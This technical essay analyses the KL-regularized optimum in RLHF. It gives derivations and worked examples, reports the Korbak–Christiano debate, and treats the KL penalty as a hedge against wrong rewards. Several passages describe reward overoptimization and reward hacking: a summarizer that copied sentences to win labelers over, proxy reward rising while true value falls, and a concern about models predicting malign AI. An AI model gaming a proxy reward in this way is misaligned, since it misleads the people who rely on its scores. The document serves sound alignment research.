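# Is the KL-regularized optimum the behaviour we want from aligned models?

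## The KL penalty and the distribution it aims at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Training pushes the model toward answers that score well and usually penalizes it for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Only one distribution over answers maximizes the average score minus the penalty. It is called the KL-regularized optimum, and it has an exact formula.

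People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, disagree about whether that solution is desirable in itself. Some think it describes how a well-behaved model should answer. Others think staying close to the earlier version only limits the damage while the score is unreliable, and would have no point if the score were right.

### How the training works

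A language model is first trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. A model at this stage, before any tuning toward a reward, is called a pretrained model. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions.

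*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a predictor into an assistant. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each answer to a prompt a single score. Then the tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts without human labels, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it toward answers with high scores. The model being adjusted in this last stage is called the policy, which we can treat here as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

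The difference between the rewards that a reward model gives two answers is the log odds that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring one, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference and a gap of 3 to about 95%. The absolute level of a reward has no meaning, because the model is trained on comparisons, which determine only the differences between rewards.

The reward model's score is also only a proxy for what the designers care about, which is how good an answer really is, its true value. The score may differ from the true value because the reward model predicts the labelers badly or because the labelers judge badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran into the second problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper on tuning language models this way. Their summarizer of Reddit posts copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time,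 and labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of cases. The researchers did not believe the summaries were that good. They suspected that labelers were checking for copying, which is quick and catches inaccuracies.

A reward model is useful even without further training. In best-of-n, the system draws n answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This takes n times as much compute at every use, which is one reason to train the preference into the policy instead.

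The penalty measures how far the trained model moves from a fixed reference model. Ouyang and colleagues used the model they had already tuned on example answers. This is the most common choice, according to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though some teams use a checkpoint from earlier in the reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues used a reference closer to the raw pretrained model. For their story-continuation tasks, they first tuned that model on a collection of books and sharpened its probabilities so that likely words became more likely.

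### The objective and its solution

The density ratio of an answer is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average logarithm of this ratio over answers drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy always gives one answer, and the reference model gives that answer 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

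The KL penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so it is asymmetric. Giving an answer more often than the reference does adds to the penalty, but an answer the policy has stopped giving adds no term of its own. The penalty would be infinite if the policy gave an answer that the reference could never produce, but ordinary language models give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability.

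Fix one prompt. Write p(y) for the probability of answer y under the reference model, π(y) for its probability under the policy, and r(y) for its proxy reward. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / p(y)]

β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Training code usually applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward at the end of the answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, the per-token penalties add up to the penalty above.

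Ziegler and colleagues printed the solution in 2019. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the objective itself back to control theory in the 2000s and gives a proof that takes a few lines. The trick is to fold the reward into the logarithm. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

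π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now π* is a proper distribution. Substituting Z·π*(y) for the denominator, and noting that the policy's probabilities sum to 1, gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*. A KL divergence is never negative, because log t never exceeds t − 1. So π* is the unique maximum, and its score is β log Z. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

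Rewritten this way, the training looks like an attempt to match one particular distribution, rather than reward maximization restrained by a penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets that distribution as a prior belief updated on evidence. The algebra does not depend on this interpretation.

### Four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives A half the time and D 1% of the time, and the reward model scores D highest.

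| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Optimum at β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.01 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.73 | | 0.96 | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.19 |

In the last column, β = 1 and the multipliers exp(r) are 1, 2.718, 7.389 and 148.4. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.404 and 1.484, which add up to Z = 4.204. Dividing each product by Z gives the column, which sums to 0.99 only because of rounding. At this optimum, the expected reward minus the KL penalty is 2.63 − 1.19 = 1.44, which is log 4.204, as the derivation requires. The unchanged reference model scores 0.73. A policy that always answers D gets the full reward of 5 but has a KL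 penalty of 4.61, so it scores 0.39.

We can also compare any two answers without computing Z. The reference odds of D against A are 1 to 50. At β = 1, a reward gap of 5 multiplies them by 148, which makes them about 3 to 1. The probabilities of B and C stay within a factor of two of each other at every β in the table, even though their reward gap of 1 would be a clear difference if it were real, because B's higher probability under the reference model offsets most of the effect of C's higher reward.

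The table doesn't show whether D is an unusually good answer that the reference model seldom produces or a string of text that the reward model scores too highly, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

Best-of-n sampling also moves probability toward high rewards, but it uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their size. With four draws, it returns A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.06, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.04. Raising D's reward from 5 to 50 would leave these probabilities unchanged, whereas the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 would then put nearly all its probability on D.

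### One optimum for every β

Only the quotient r/β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If the rewards in the table were 0, 2, 4 and 10, then β = 2 would produce the distribution now listed under β = 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the distribution, because the constant cancels against Z. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues) shifted its rewards so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which did not change the optimum.

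A value of β therefore has no meaning without the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have variance 1 over the reference model's answers, and set β to 0.1 for news summaries. If one answer's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are then multiplied by exp(10), about 22,000. These summaries ran to as many as 75 tokens, and at that length the reference probabilities of two summaries differ by the same factor if one summary's tokens are, on average, 14% likelier. For long answers, a modest-looking change in either the per-token probabilities or the reward can therefore decide which answer is more likely.

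So "the optimum" is a family of distributions, one for each value of β. As β grows, the optimum approaches the reference model. As β goes to zero, it approaches a policy that gives only the highest-scoring answer or, when several tie, divides its probability among them in the reference model's proportions. At β = 0.5, the optimum in the example already gives D 94% of the time. Anyone who says an aligned model should behave like the optimum has to say which β they mean and why.

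The choice of reference model matters as much. Suppose a team trains to the optimum at β = 2, uses the result as the new reference model, and trains again with the same rewards and the same β. The two tilts multiply, so the policy ends up with the distribution in the β = 1 column. Each further round moves it closer to always giving D. A penalty toward a recent checkpoint slows this change, but it does not keep the policy near the original model if the checkpoint keeps being updated.

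### What training actually reaches

The formula gives the optimum over all possible distributions, but a training run updates one network for a limited number of steps and may end far from that optimum.

Ziegler and colleagues measured how far a trained policy falls short of the optimum when the reward is known exactly. They trained a policy to write cheerful story continuations, using a classifier of positive Amazon reviews as the reward instead of human judgments. To estimate the optimum, they drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their usual number, the policy still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. This check works only for small divergences, because at larger ones the optimum favors continuations so rare under the reference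 model that sampling hardly ever produces them.

They also noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Each β has only one optimum, so not all of these runs can have reached it. To control the divergence, they chose a target (10 nats for the cheerful continuations, 6 for the vividly descriptive ones) and adjusted β by up to 2% per step until the policy settled there. Ten nats over a 24-token continuation is about 0.4 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 1.5 times as likely as it was before training.

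Even unlimited training may not produce π*. The Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, which grew out of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, points out that in general no setting of a Transformer's weights reproduces π* (the Transformer is the standard architecture for language models). The identity derived above is still useful here, since Dymetman shows that maximizing the objective over any restricted set of policies finds the member of that set with the smallest divergence from π*. But this divergence is asymmetric, and the nearest reachable policy may differ from π* in ways that people care about.

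Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) write in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence and do not always include the KL penalty. Lambert reports that several recent recipes have dropped it. A fault in a trained model is therefore weak evidence against the optimum unless someone shows that the optimum has the same fault.

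### Three jobs for one penalty

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for using the KL penalty. It worked as an entropy bonus, an incentive to keep answers varied. It kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In the story tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

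Stiennon and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, kept the first two reasons and left out the last. Ouyang and colleagues mention only "over-optimization of the reward model", which means training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same motive. A plausible explanation is that the reward had changed. Once labelers were judging the overall quality of an answer, including its coherence, the reference model no longer had to supply coherence.

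These reasons suggest three possible roles for the penalty. It may be part of the goal, because the reference model contains something the designers want and the reward leaves out. It may be a hedge against a wrong reward. Or it may aid training by keeping the policy trying varied answers and stopping it from changing too abruptly. The "entropy bonus" fits both the first and third roles, because users might value variety in the finished model for its own sake, and variety during training helps the policy discover good answers. Stiennon and colleagues describe the bonus as encouraging exploration and as deterring collapse onto a single mode, and the second phrase could refer to either role.

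One question separates the roles. Suppose the reward were exactly right: would the designers still want the penalty?

Someone who sees the KL penalty as a hedge against wrong rewards would answer no. If the rewards in the example are the true values, a policy that always gives D is worth 5 per answer, while the optimum at β = 1 is worth 2.63 and gives the worthless answer A one time in eight. A hedger would accept that loss only because the 5 might be false. If D is actually worth nothing, some tilting away from the reference model still helps, but too much undoes the gain. The average value is 0.68 for the reference model, 0.94 for the optimum at β = 2, 0.86 at β = 1, and zero for a policy that always gives D.

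Someone who sees the KL penalty as a training aid might keep it during the run even with a perfect reward, but would not care about the distribution it aims at, and would accept any other method that kept learning steady. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post expected that careful tuning of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in all three OpenAI papers, could make the penalty unnecessary, because PPO itself limits the size of each update.

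Only those who see the KL penalty as part of the goal would say that the regularized optimum is the behaviour we want, and they have to explain what a perfect reward could be missing. One candidate is the spread of answers across many users or many attempts. The reward scores answers one at a time, and the expected reward is a weighted average of those scores, so no mixture of answers can beat the best single answer. If designers care about the spread, a reward that is right about every individual answer still omits it. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a reward counts as "exactly right". The post argues that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one answer were truly the best, nobody should want a model that gives only that answer. A commenter replied that if diversity matters it belongs in the reward, and that staying close to the original distribution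 "feels like more of a hack".

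## The argument that the optimum is the right target

That exchange took place under a forum post by Korbak, who thinks the KL penalty is not a hack. In the paper behind the post, Korbak and colleagues argue that plain reward maximization is the wrong problem to set a language model, and that the penalty turns it into a better problem whose solution is the KL-regularized optimum. On this view, designers should want that optimum even when they trust the reward.

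The argument has four steps:

1. A language model should represent a varied distribution over texts, not choose one best text.
2. The reference model is a prior, the distribution that designers start from before they take any reward into account.
3. The exponentiated reward, exp(r/β), is evidence about each text.
4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence and rescales. The result, the posterior, is the distribution the trained model should have.

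Nobody in the debate questions that the KL-regularized optimum has the same formula as a Bayesian posterior. They disagree about whether the reference model is really a prior and the reward is really evidence, and whether a model should sample its answers from a posterior at all.

Korbak and his co-authors separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, a distinction even a sceptic of their proposal can accept. A team can fail by choosing a target that doesn't reflect what people want, or by training a model that doesn't approximate the target well. In the forum discussion, Korbak complained that researchers rarely treat the target as something they could write down and analyze. Researchers could even read samples from it before training anything, using the reweighting that Ziegler and colleagues used to estimate the optimum.

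### Would anyone want only the best answer?

Korbak and colleagues use the term "distribution collapse" for cases where reward maximization leaves only the top-scoring text. They cite reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. Better exploration would not help, because even if training covered every possible text, the model would still end up producing only the top-scoring one. Korbak wrote in the forum discussion that "the optimal policy itself is the problem". The paper therefore extends its objection to a perfect reward.

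The forum version illustrates collapse with an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2021). They trained a language model without a KL penalty, using a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Although infinitely many sentences contain the word and one mention earns the full reward, the model ended up mentioning Paris as often as it could.

This is a real failure, but it does not support the claim about perfect rewards. A policy that wrote varied sentences with one "Paris" each would also have scored 1, so the reward did not require the repetition. Something in the training produced it, perhaps because repeating the word makes a model less likely to leave it out entirely. The reward was also not perfect. One commenter similarly argued that collapse onto a bad output is clearly bad, but that the paper had not explained what was wrong with collapse onto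 the best output.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of all three OpenAI papers described earlier, rejected the premise. "The optimal action is not random," he wrote, and a model should give the output that looks best in light of its beliefs. His approach is more accurate when a question has one right answer. If a model gives a 70% chance to one answer and 30% to another, it is right 70% of the time when it always gives the likelier answer, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time when it samples with those probabilities.

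Another commenter contrasted predicting the weather, where a forecaster should spread probability over several outcomes, with finding the shortest path through a maze, where the exact path is better than a spread over the best few. The maze example supports Christiano's view, and I think the weather example does too, because a single best answer can contain all the uncertainty a user needs. A weather service that is 70% sure of rain reports a 70% chance each time, rather than announcing rain on a random 70% of such days.

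Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that for tasks such as translation people may care only about the single best output. But they see two uses for a full distribution. People can measure how unsure the model is, and a system can draw many outputs and compare them, which often works better than taking the most probable one. For example, a system can work through a question several times and return the most common final answer. These are good reasons for a system to have a distribution internally, but in this example the system uses it to choose one answer, which is what Christiano asked for.

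That leaves cases where users want variety for its own sake, or want several attempts at a problem. Christiano would make the reward account for this. If earlier attempts have failed, the reward for the next one should be its chance of succeeding given those failures, which is lower the more it resembles them. He saw no reason why staying close to web text would be a good way to get ten different samples. In the four-answer example, ten draws from the reference model contain about five copies of A.

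Christiano's proposal requires a reward that scores an answer in light of other answers. He granted that this is hard in the short run and called matching web text a shortcut. The KL-regularized objective equals the expected value of r(y) + β log p(y) − β log π(y), and the paper presents the penalty as a way of putting the reference model's variety into the reward. Both sides would therefore reward variety in the objective, but they disagree about whether the reference model's variety is the kind worth rewarding.

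### The reference model as a prior

Christiano wondered why Korbak seemed to regard web text as more fundamental than Christiano did. Korbak suggested that the human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values in web text might be valuable in themselves. If web text is already roughly aligned with what people want, training only has to adjust a model of that text, and the reward model only has to work on similar text. Korbak added that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly.

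Most of this reply defends staying close to the pretrained model as a hedge against a flawed reward. Closeness makes the reward model's job easier and protects against its errors, but neither benefit would matter if the reward were right. Only the suggestion that web text has value in itself makes closeness part of the goal, and Korbak qualified that suggestion with "maybe".

Human text also contains much that nobody wants to preserve. The paper opens by noting that language models pick up offensiveness, bias and dishonesty from their training data. Suppose the reference model repeats a popular misconception ten times as often as the correction. The correction's reward must then be 2.3β higher just to make the two equally likely, and 6.9β higher to make the correction a hundred times likelier. Requiring this extra reward would be reasonable if popularity were good evidence of truth, but a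 text's probability also depends on habit, phrasing and length. A careful 300-word answer usually has a far lower probability than a careless 20-word one because it contains more tokens.

Developers usually tune the reference model on example answers, which may remove some of the faults of web text but also weakens the argument from accumulated human knowledge. Hired contractors partly shaped the prior that Ouyang and colleagues used, and it is hard to see why the exact relative probabilities of its answers should be preserved. If a team reuses a trained policy as the next reference model and keeps the same reward, it counts the same evidence twice in Bayesian terms, because the new prior already includes that reward.

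Jacob Hilton, the commenter who thought a well-tuned PPO could replace the penalty, expected the same of other methods that limit how much the policy changes. Korbak found this plausible and replied that stopping early or restricting each update is an implicit KL penalty, so it still amounts to updating a prior. This reply extends the Bayesian reading to more methods. But a run that stops early ends somewhere near the reference model, and generally not at the optimum for any β. If all gradual training counts as updating a prior, the reading no longer identifies one distribution as the right one.

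### The reward as evidence

An ordinary Bayesian update conditions on an observed event that has some probability under each hypothesis. With a reward, it is less clear what that event is. The appendix to the forum version introduces an event, "the model is optimal", and sets its probability for each text to exp(r), where r is the text's reward. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the reward must never be positive. Any reward with an upper limit can meet this condition after subtracting a constant, which leaves the optimum unchanged.

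We can turn this event into a procedure. In the four-answer example at β = 1, we subtract 5 from every reward, so that D has a reward of 0. We then draw an answer from the reference model and keep it with probability exp(r), which is 0.7% for A, 1.8% for B, 5.0% for C and 100% for D. If we reject the answer, we draw again. We keep about one draw in 35, and the kept answers follow the KL-regularized optimum exactly. The optimum is therefore a posterior, given that this random filter kept the answer. But the designers invented the filter, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the answers it keeps to those that a stricter or looser filter would keep.

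The optimum's probabilities are sometimes meaningful. The appendix gives the example of a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimum is what the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. This interpretation requires β = 1, because setting β to 0.1 would raise each text's probability of being inoffensive to the tenth power, as though ten independent judges had all passed the text when only one had looked at it.

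When rewards are learned from human comparisons, the optimum at β = 1 can also be interpreted as the distribution of a labeler's choices when choosing one answer from an enormous pool of reference-model answers. The reward model sets the odds between any two copies in the pool. In the example, the labeler would choose D only 35% of the time, despite preferring it to A by 148 to 1, because the pool holds 50 copies of A for every copy of D. Real people don't choose like this, since someone who sees 50 copies of a worse answer and one copy of a better one will take the better one.

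Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on settings such as β. This is a serious gap in an argument about the right target, because each β gives a different target. Their perspective also doesn't match how Bayesian inference usually works, where more data gradually outweigh the prior. Ten times as many human comparisons would make a reward model more accurate, but they would not generally make its rewards larger, so the reference model would keep its weight unless someone lowered β. Someone using the penalty as a hedge would have a clear reason to lower β once the reward model was more accurate.

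### Conditioning a predictor

In reply to Christiano, another commenter considered the case where designers want a model that predicts the world well. Staying close to the pretrained model is then itself the goal, and the reward only selects which of its predictions to draw out. The commenter also doubted that feedback would ever be good enough for a task like telling the truth, and valued the penalty as protection, but the argument from prediction does not depend on that doubt.

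*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea at length. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor that sees the world through a kind of camera, the process that collects its training text. To predict a text well, the model has to infer facts behind it, such as who is writing and what has happened to them. A prompt works as an observation. If a prompt describes a researcher starting a project and then asks for an observation from a year later, the model has to predict the year's work to produce it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is another way to impose a condition, useful when designers can recognize the text they want but cannot write its beginning as a prompt.

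Here the penalty is needed even when the reward is accurate. Suppose designers want to know what a careful researcher would write, and the reward correctly measures how careful a text looks. Pushing that reward as high as possible would produce text that looks more careful than any researcher's, so it would no longer be a prediction. The reference probabilities matter because they are the model's estimates of what is likely, so the reference should be the pretrained predictor, or a model whose tuning amounted to conditioning that predictor further. A reference tuned in some other way no longer provides forecasts.

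A model that conditions correctly can still be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues stress that users can condition only on observations, such as a camera image. An image of a diamond in a vault is also consistent with a thief having taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, text that people rate as helpful could come from a helpful author or from one pretending to be helpful. They worry most about a model predicting the output of a malign AI system without anyone noticing. Such a model might be exactly at the KL-regularized optimum. They still consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

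### Models that act over many steps

One commenter asked about models that send queries to a search engine or hold a conversation, where the results depend on the environment as well as the model's text. Korbak replied that such a policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that reward maximization would probably collapse each of them onto a single best action. He added, "Arguably, that's what you want in RL."

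He then conceded that the dispute is mostly a philosophical one about what a language model is for. If people want "a decision-maker acting in a world", staying close to the original distribution may be useful only as a means to an end. If they want a conversational oracle, a store of knowledge and common sense, closeness to human text may have value in itself. The commenter was not persuaded that the oracle case was the one to care about, because alignment researchers study language models largely as stand-ins for future agents.

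This concession applies to more systems now than in 2022, because models that use tools have become common. Lambert reports that regularization is returning with tool use, but in a form that limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples rather than from a reference model. A fixed prior has little role in that kind of penalty.

Equating the optimum with the posterior also requires care when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and the reference model picks each option half the time. With β = 1, the KL-regularized policy depends on the average rewards, 1 and 0.5, so it takes the sure reward 62% of the time. If we instead update the distribution over whole histories, including the gamble's outcome, a win gets a weight of exp(5), about 148, and the posterior puts 85% on histories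 in which the agent gambled. In another forum comment, Korbak described this optimism bias, in which the agent in effect assumes that the best next state will always occur, however unlikely it is.

Designers can avoid the bias by updating only the agent's choices and leaving the odds of the gamble alone. Exploration is a separate difficulty, because an agent must consider what it will learn from its actions. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that a popular approximation that treats reinforcement learning as inference can perform poorly even in very simple problems, although a small modification fixes it. Calling a target a posterior therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent following it will act well.

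### Yes-or-no rewards

The Bayesian reading is most convincing when the reward is a yes-or-no test, worth 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. Automatic checks of a final answer or a program also have this form. Passing the test is a real event, so we can treat the reward as evidence without inventing a hypothetical event.

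Reward alone does not distinguish between policies that always pass. As Dymetman points out, a policy that repeats one passing answer scores the same as a policy that spreads its probability over all of them. One of these policies is the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on passing. It gives failing answers zero probability and keeps the passing answers in their original proportions. Anyone can sample from it by drawing from the reference model until an answer passes.

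The filtered model is also the perfect policy nearest to the reference model. Let A be the share of reference-model answers that pass. For any policy q that always passes,

KL(q, reference) = KL(q, filtered) − log A

The last term is the same for every such policy, and the divergence from the filtered model is zero only for the filtered model itself. So the filtered model is the perfect policy closest to the reference model. If half the reference model's answers pass, the distance between the two is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

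Dymetman illustrates this with five answers, of which the first three pass. The table adds the KL-regularized optimum at three values of β.

| Answer | Passes? | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
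| 4 | No | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Share passing | | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.993 | 1 |

As β goes to zero, the optimum converges to the filtered model. Every passing answer gets the same multiplier, exp(1/β), so the passing answers keep their relative proportions while the probability of the failing ones goes to zero. At exactly β = 0, the objective again gives all perfect policies the same score, so some penalty, however weak, is needed to select the filtered model from among them.

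β also becomes easier to interpret. The odds of passing are the reference model's odds times exp(1/β), so a team can choose the share of answers that should pass and work out β from that. For a 90% pass rate, Dymetman calculates a β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90% of the time, β is infinite and no training is needed. The same β therefore means different things for different reference models, while a target pass rate means the same thing for all of them.

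Christiano's main objection no longer applies here, because in the limit the penalty doesn't reduce the reward. The reference model affects only the choice among answers that score equally on the test, and it can supply qualities the test doesn't measure. With the "Paris" reward, the filtered model would write the ordinary, varied sentences in which the reference model mentions Paris, which is surely closer to what a designer would want than endless repetition.

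The reference model's proportions are still not always a good way to choose among answers that pass the test. If the test checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, faulty derivations that reach the right number also pass, and the filtered model produces them in the same ratio to sound ones as the reference model did. Sampling from the filtered model is also an inefficient way to get varied answers. Three independent draws from the filtered model in the table produce all three passing answers only 19% of the time, whereas a system that remembered its earlier answers could produce all three in three attempts.

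The result also depends on all passing answers having exactly the same reward. If the reward of answer 1 rises from 1 to 1.01, the optimum gives only answer 1 as β goes to zero. At β = 0.001, the difference multiplies the odds of answer 1 relative to each other passing answer by about 22,000. The filtered model is the limit only if the designers have decided that all passing answers are equally good.

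### Why training may miss the filtered model

A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, because it would have to adjust every choice of token according to how likely each continuation is to lead to a passing answer. Repeating one passing answer is easier, since the network only has to learn which token comes next at each point. Dymetman argues that when the network can't represent the filtered model, a weak penalty pushes training toward a few answers that reliably pass.

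The five-answer example shows how. Suppose a network cannot reach the filtered model and has only three policies available. The first nearly keeps the filtered model's proportions but passes 93% of the time. The second passes 98% of the time but gives answer 3 in 88% of cases. The third always gives answer 1. The objective ranks the first policy highest when β is above about 0.064, the second when β is between about 0.019 and 0.064, and the third below that. As β falls, smaller gains in the pass rate are enough to outweigh a loss of variety.

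Dymetman also trained a tiny model on strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 strings pass. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it could not use the first symbol when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six passing strings other than 000, 111 and 222, which the trained model had almost stopped producing.

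The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. A model that conditions only on the previous symbol can pass every time only if each middle symbol determines both of its neighbors, which leaves at most three strings. Such a model could still spread its probability over 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions. This policy always passes and is closer to the reference model than one that always gives 000, so it scores higher on the objective at every β. Gradient ascent, which improves the policy in small steps, failed to find it. Dymetman reports that training also collapsed at small β when the model could condition on both earlier symbols and represent the filtered model exactly.

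An alternative is to reverse the divergence and minimize KL(filtered, policy), which penalizes a policy for neglecting any passing answer. The usual direction doesn't work with the filtered model as the target, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that ever fails, and every ordinary language model sometimes fails. Dymetman favors the reversed version and notes that the tiny model could get much closer to the filtered model this way. But the best policy by that measure passed only about 39% of the time, against 35% for the reference model. With a model this limited, designers had to give up either most of the variety or most of the correctness.

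## How the penalty protects against a wrong reward

A designer who rejects the Bayesian argument may still want the KL penalty as protection against a faulty reward model. The usual reason, given in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are most reliable.

Suppose labelers in the four-answer example compare 1,000 pairs of answers drawn from the reference model. About 750 pairs include A, but only about 20 include D, so the reward model has much less evidence about D. Let the true values of A, B, C and D be 0, 1, 2 and −5. The proxy reward matches the true values of the first three answers but overstates the value of D by 10.

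| | Reference model | Optimum at β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of D | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| Average true value | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 | −0.90 |

As β falls, moving probability from A to C first raises the true value, which peaks near β = 4.2. Overoptimization begins below that point, because the growing probability of D lowers the true value more than the better answers raise it. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a team tracking only the proxy would miss the decline.

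*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error in a policy's average reward. The error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training answers, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from those answers. If the training answers came from the reference model, the factor is the square root of the average density ratio over the policy's answers. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 1, so the bound equals the factor. At β = 1 the bound is 3.63, close to the 3.53 by which the proxy overstates the policy's value. At β = 4 the bound is 1.04.

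This factor depends on the density ratios themselves, while the KL divergence depends on their logarithms, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small factor. This matters when the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

### Which errors the penalty covers

Any limit on movement would reduce exposure to errors, so why use KL in particular? Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that maximizing the KL-regularized objective is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary, who sees the policy and then lowers its rewards at a cost. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward this adversary can make. (Both papers write β for the inverse of the β used here.)

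Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the proxy overstates answer y, so that the true value is r(y) − Δ(y). A negative Δ means that the proxy understates the answer. Consider every pattern of errors that satisfies

Σ p(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

For any policy π, the regularized objective equals the lowest average true value that these errors could produce:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, p) = min over Δ of Σ π(y) [r(y) − Δ(y)]

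To prove this, we need to show that the average overstatement can reach β KL(π, p) but never exceed it. The difference between the two is

Σ π(y) Δ(y) − β KL(π, p) = β Σ π(y) log [p(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) / π(y)]

Since log t never exceeds t − 1, the right-hand side is at most β[Σ p(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) − 1], and the condition on Δ makes this at most zero. The error Δ(y) = β log [π(y)/p(y)] reaches the limit, because its average under the policy is β KL(π, p). It satisfies the condition with equality because the policy's probabilities sum to 1.

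The worst error therefore overstates rewards most for the answers whose probability the policy has raised most. At the KL-regularized optimum, the error for answer y is r(y) − β log Z, so every answer has the same true value, β log Z. In the example at β = 1, the worst error understates the reward of A by 1.44 and B by 0.44, and overstates that of C by 0.56 and D by 3.56. All four answers are then worth 1.44, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference is typical of an equilibrium in game theory.

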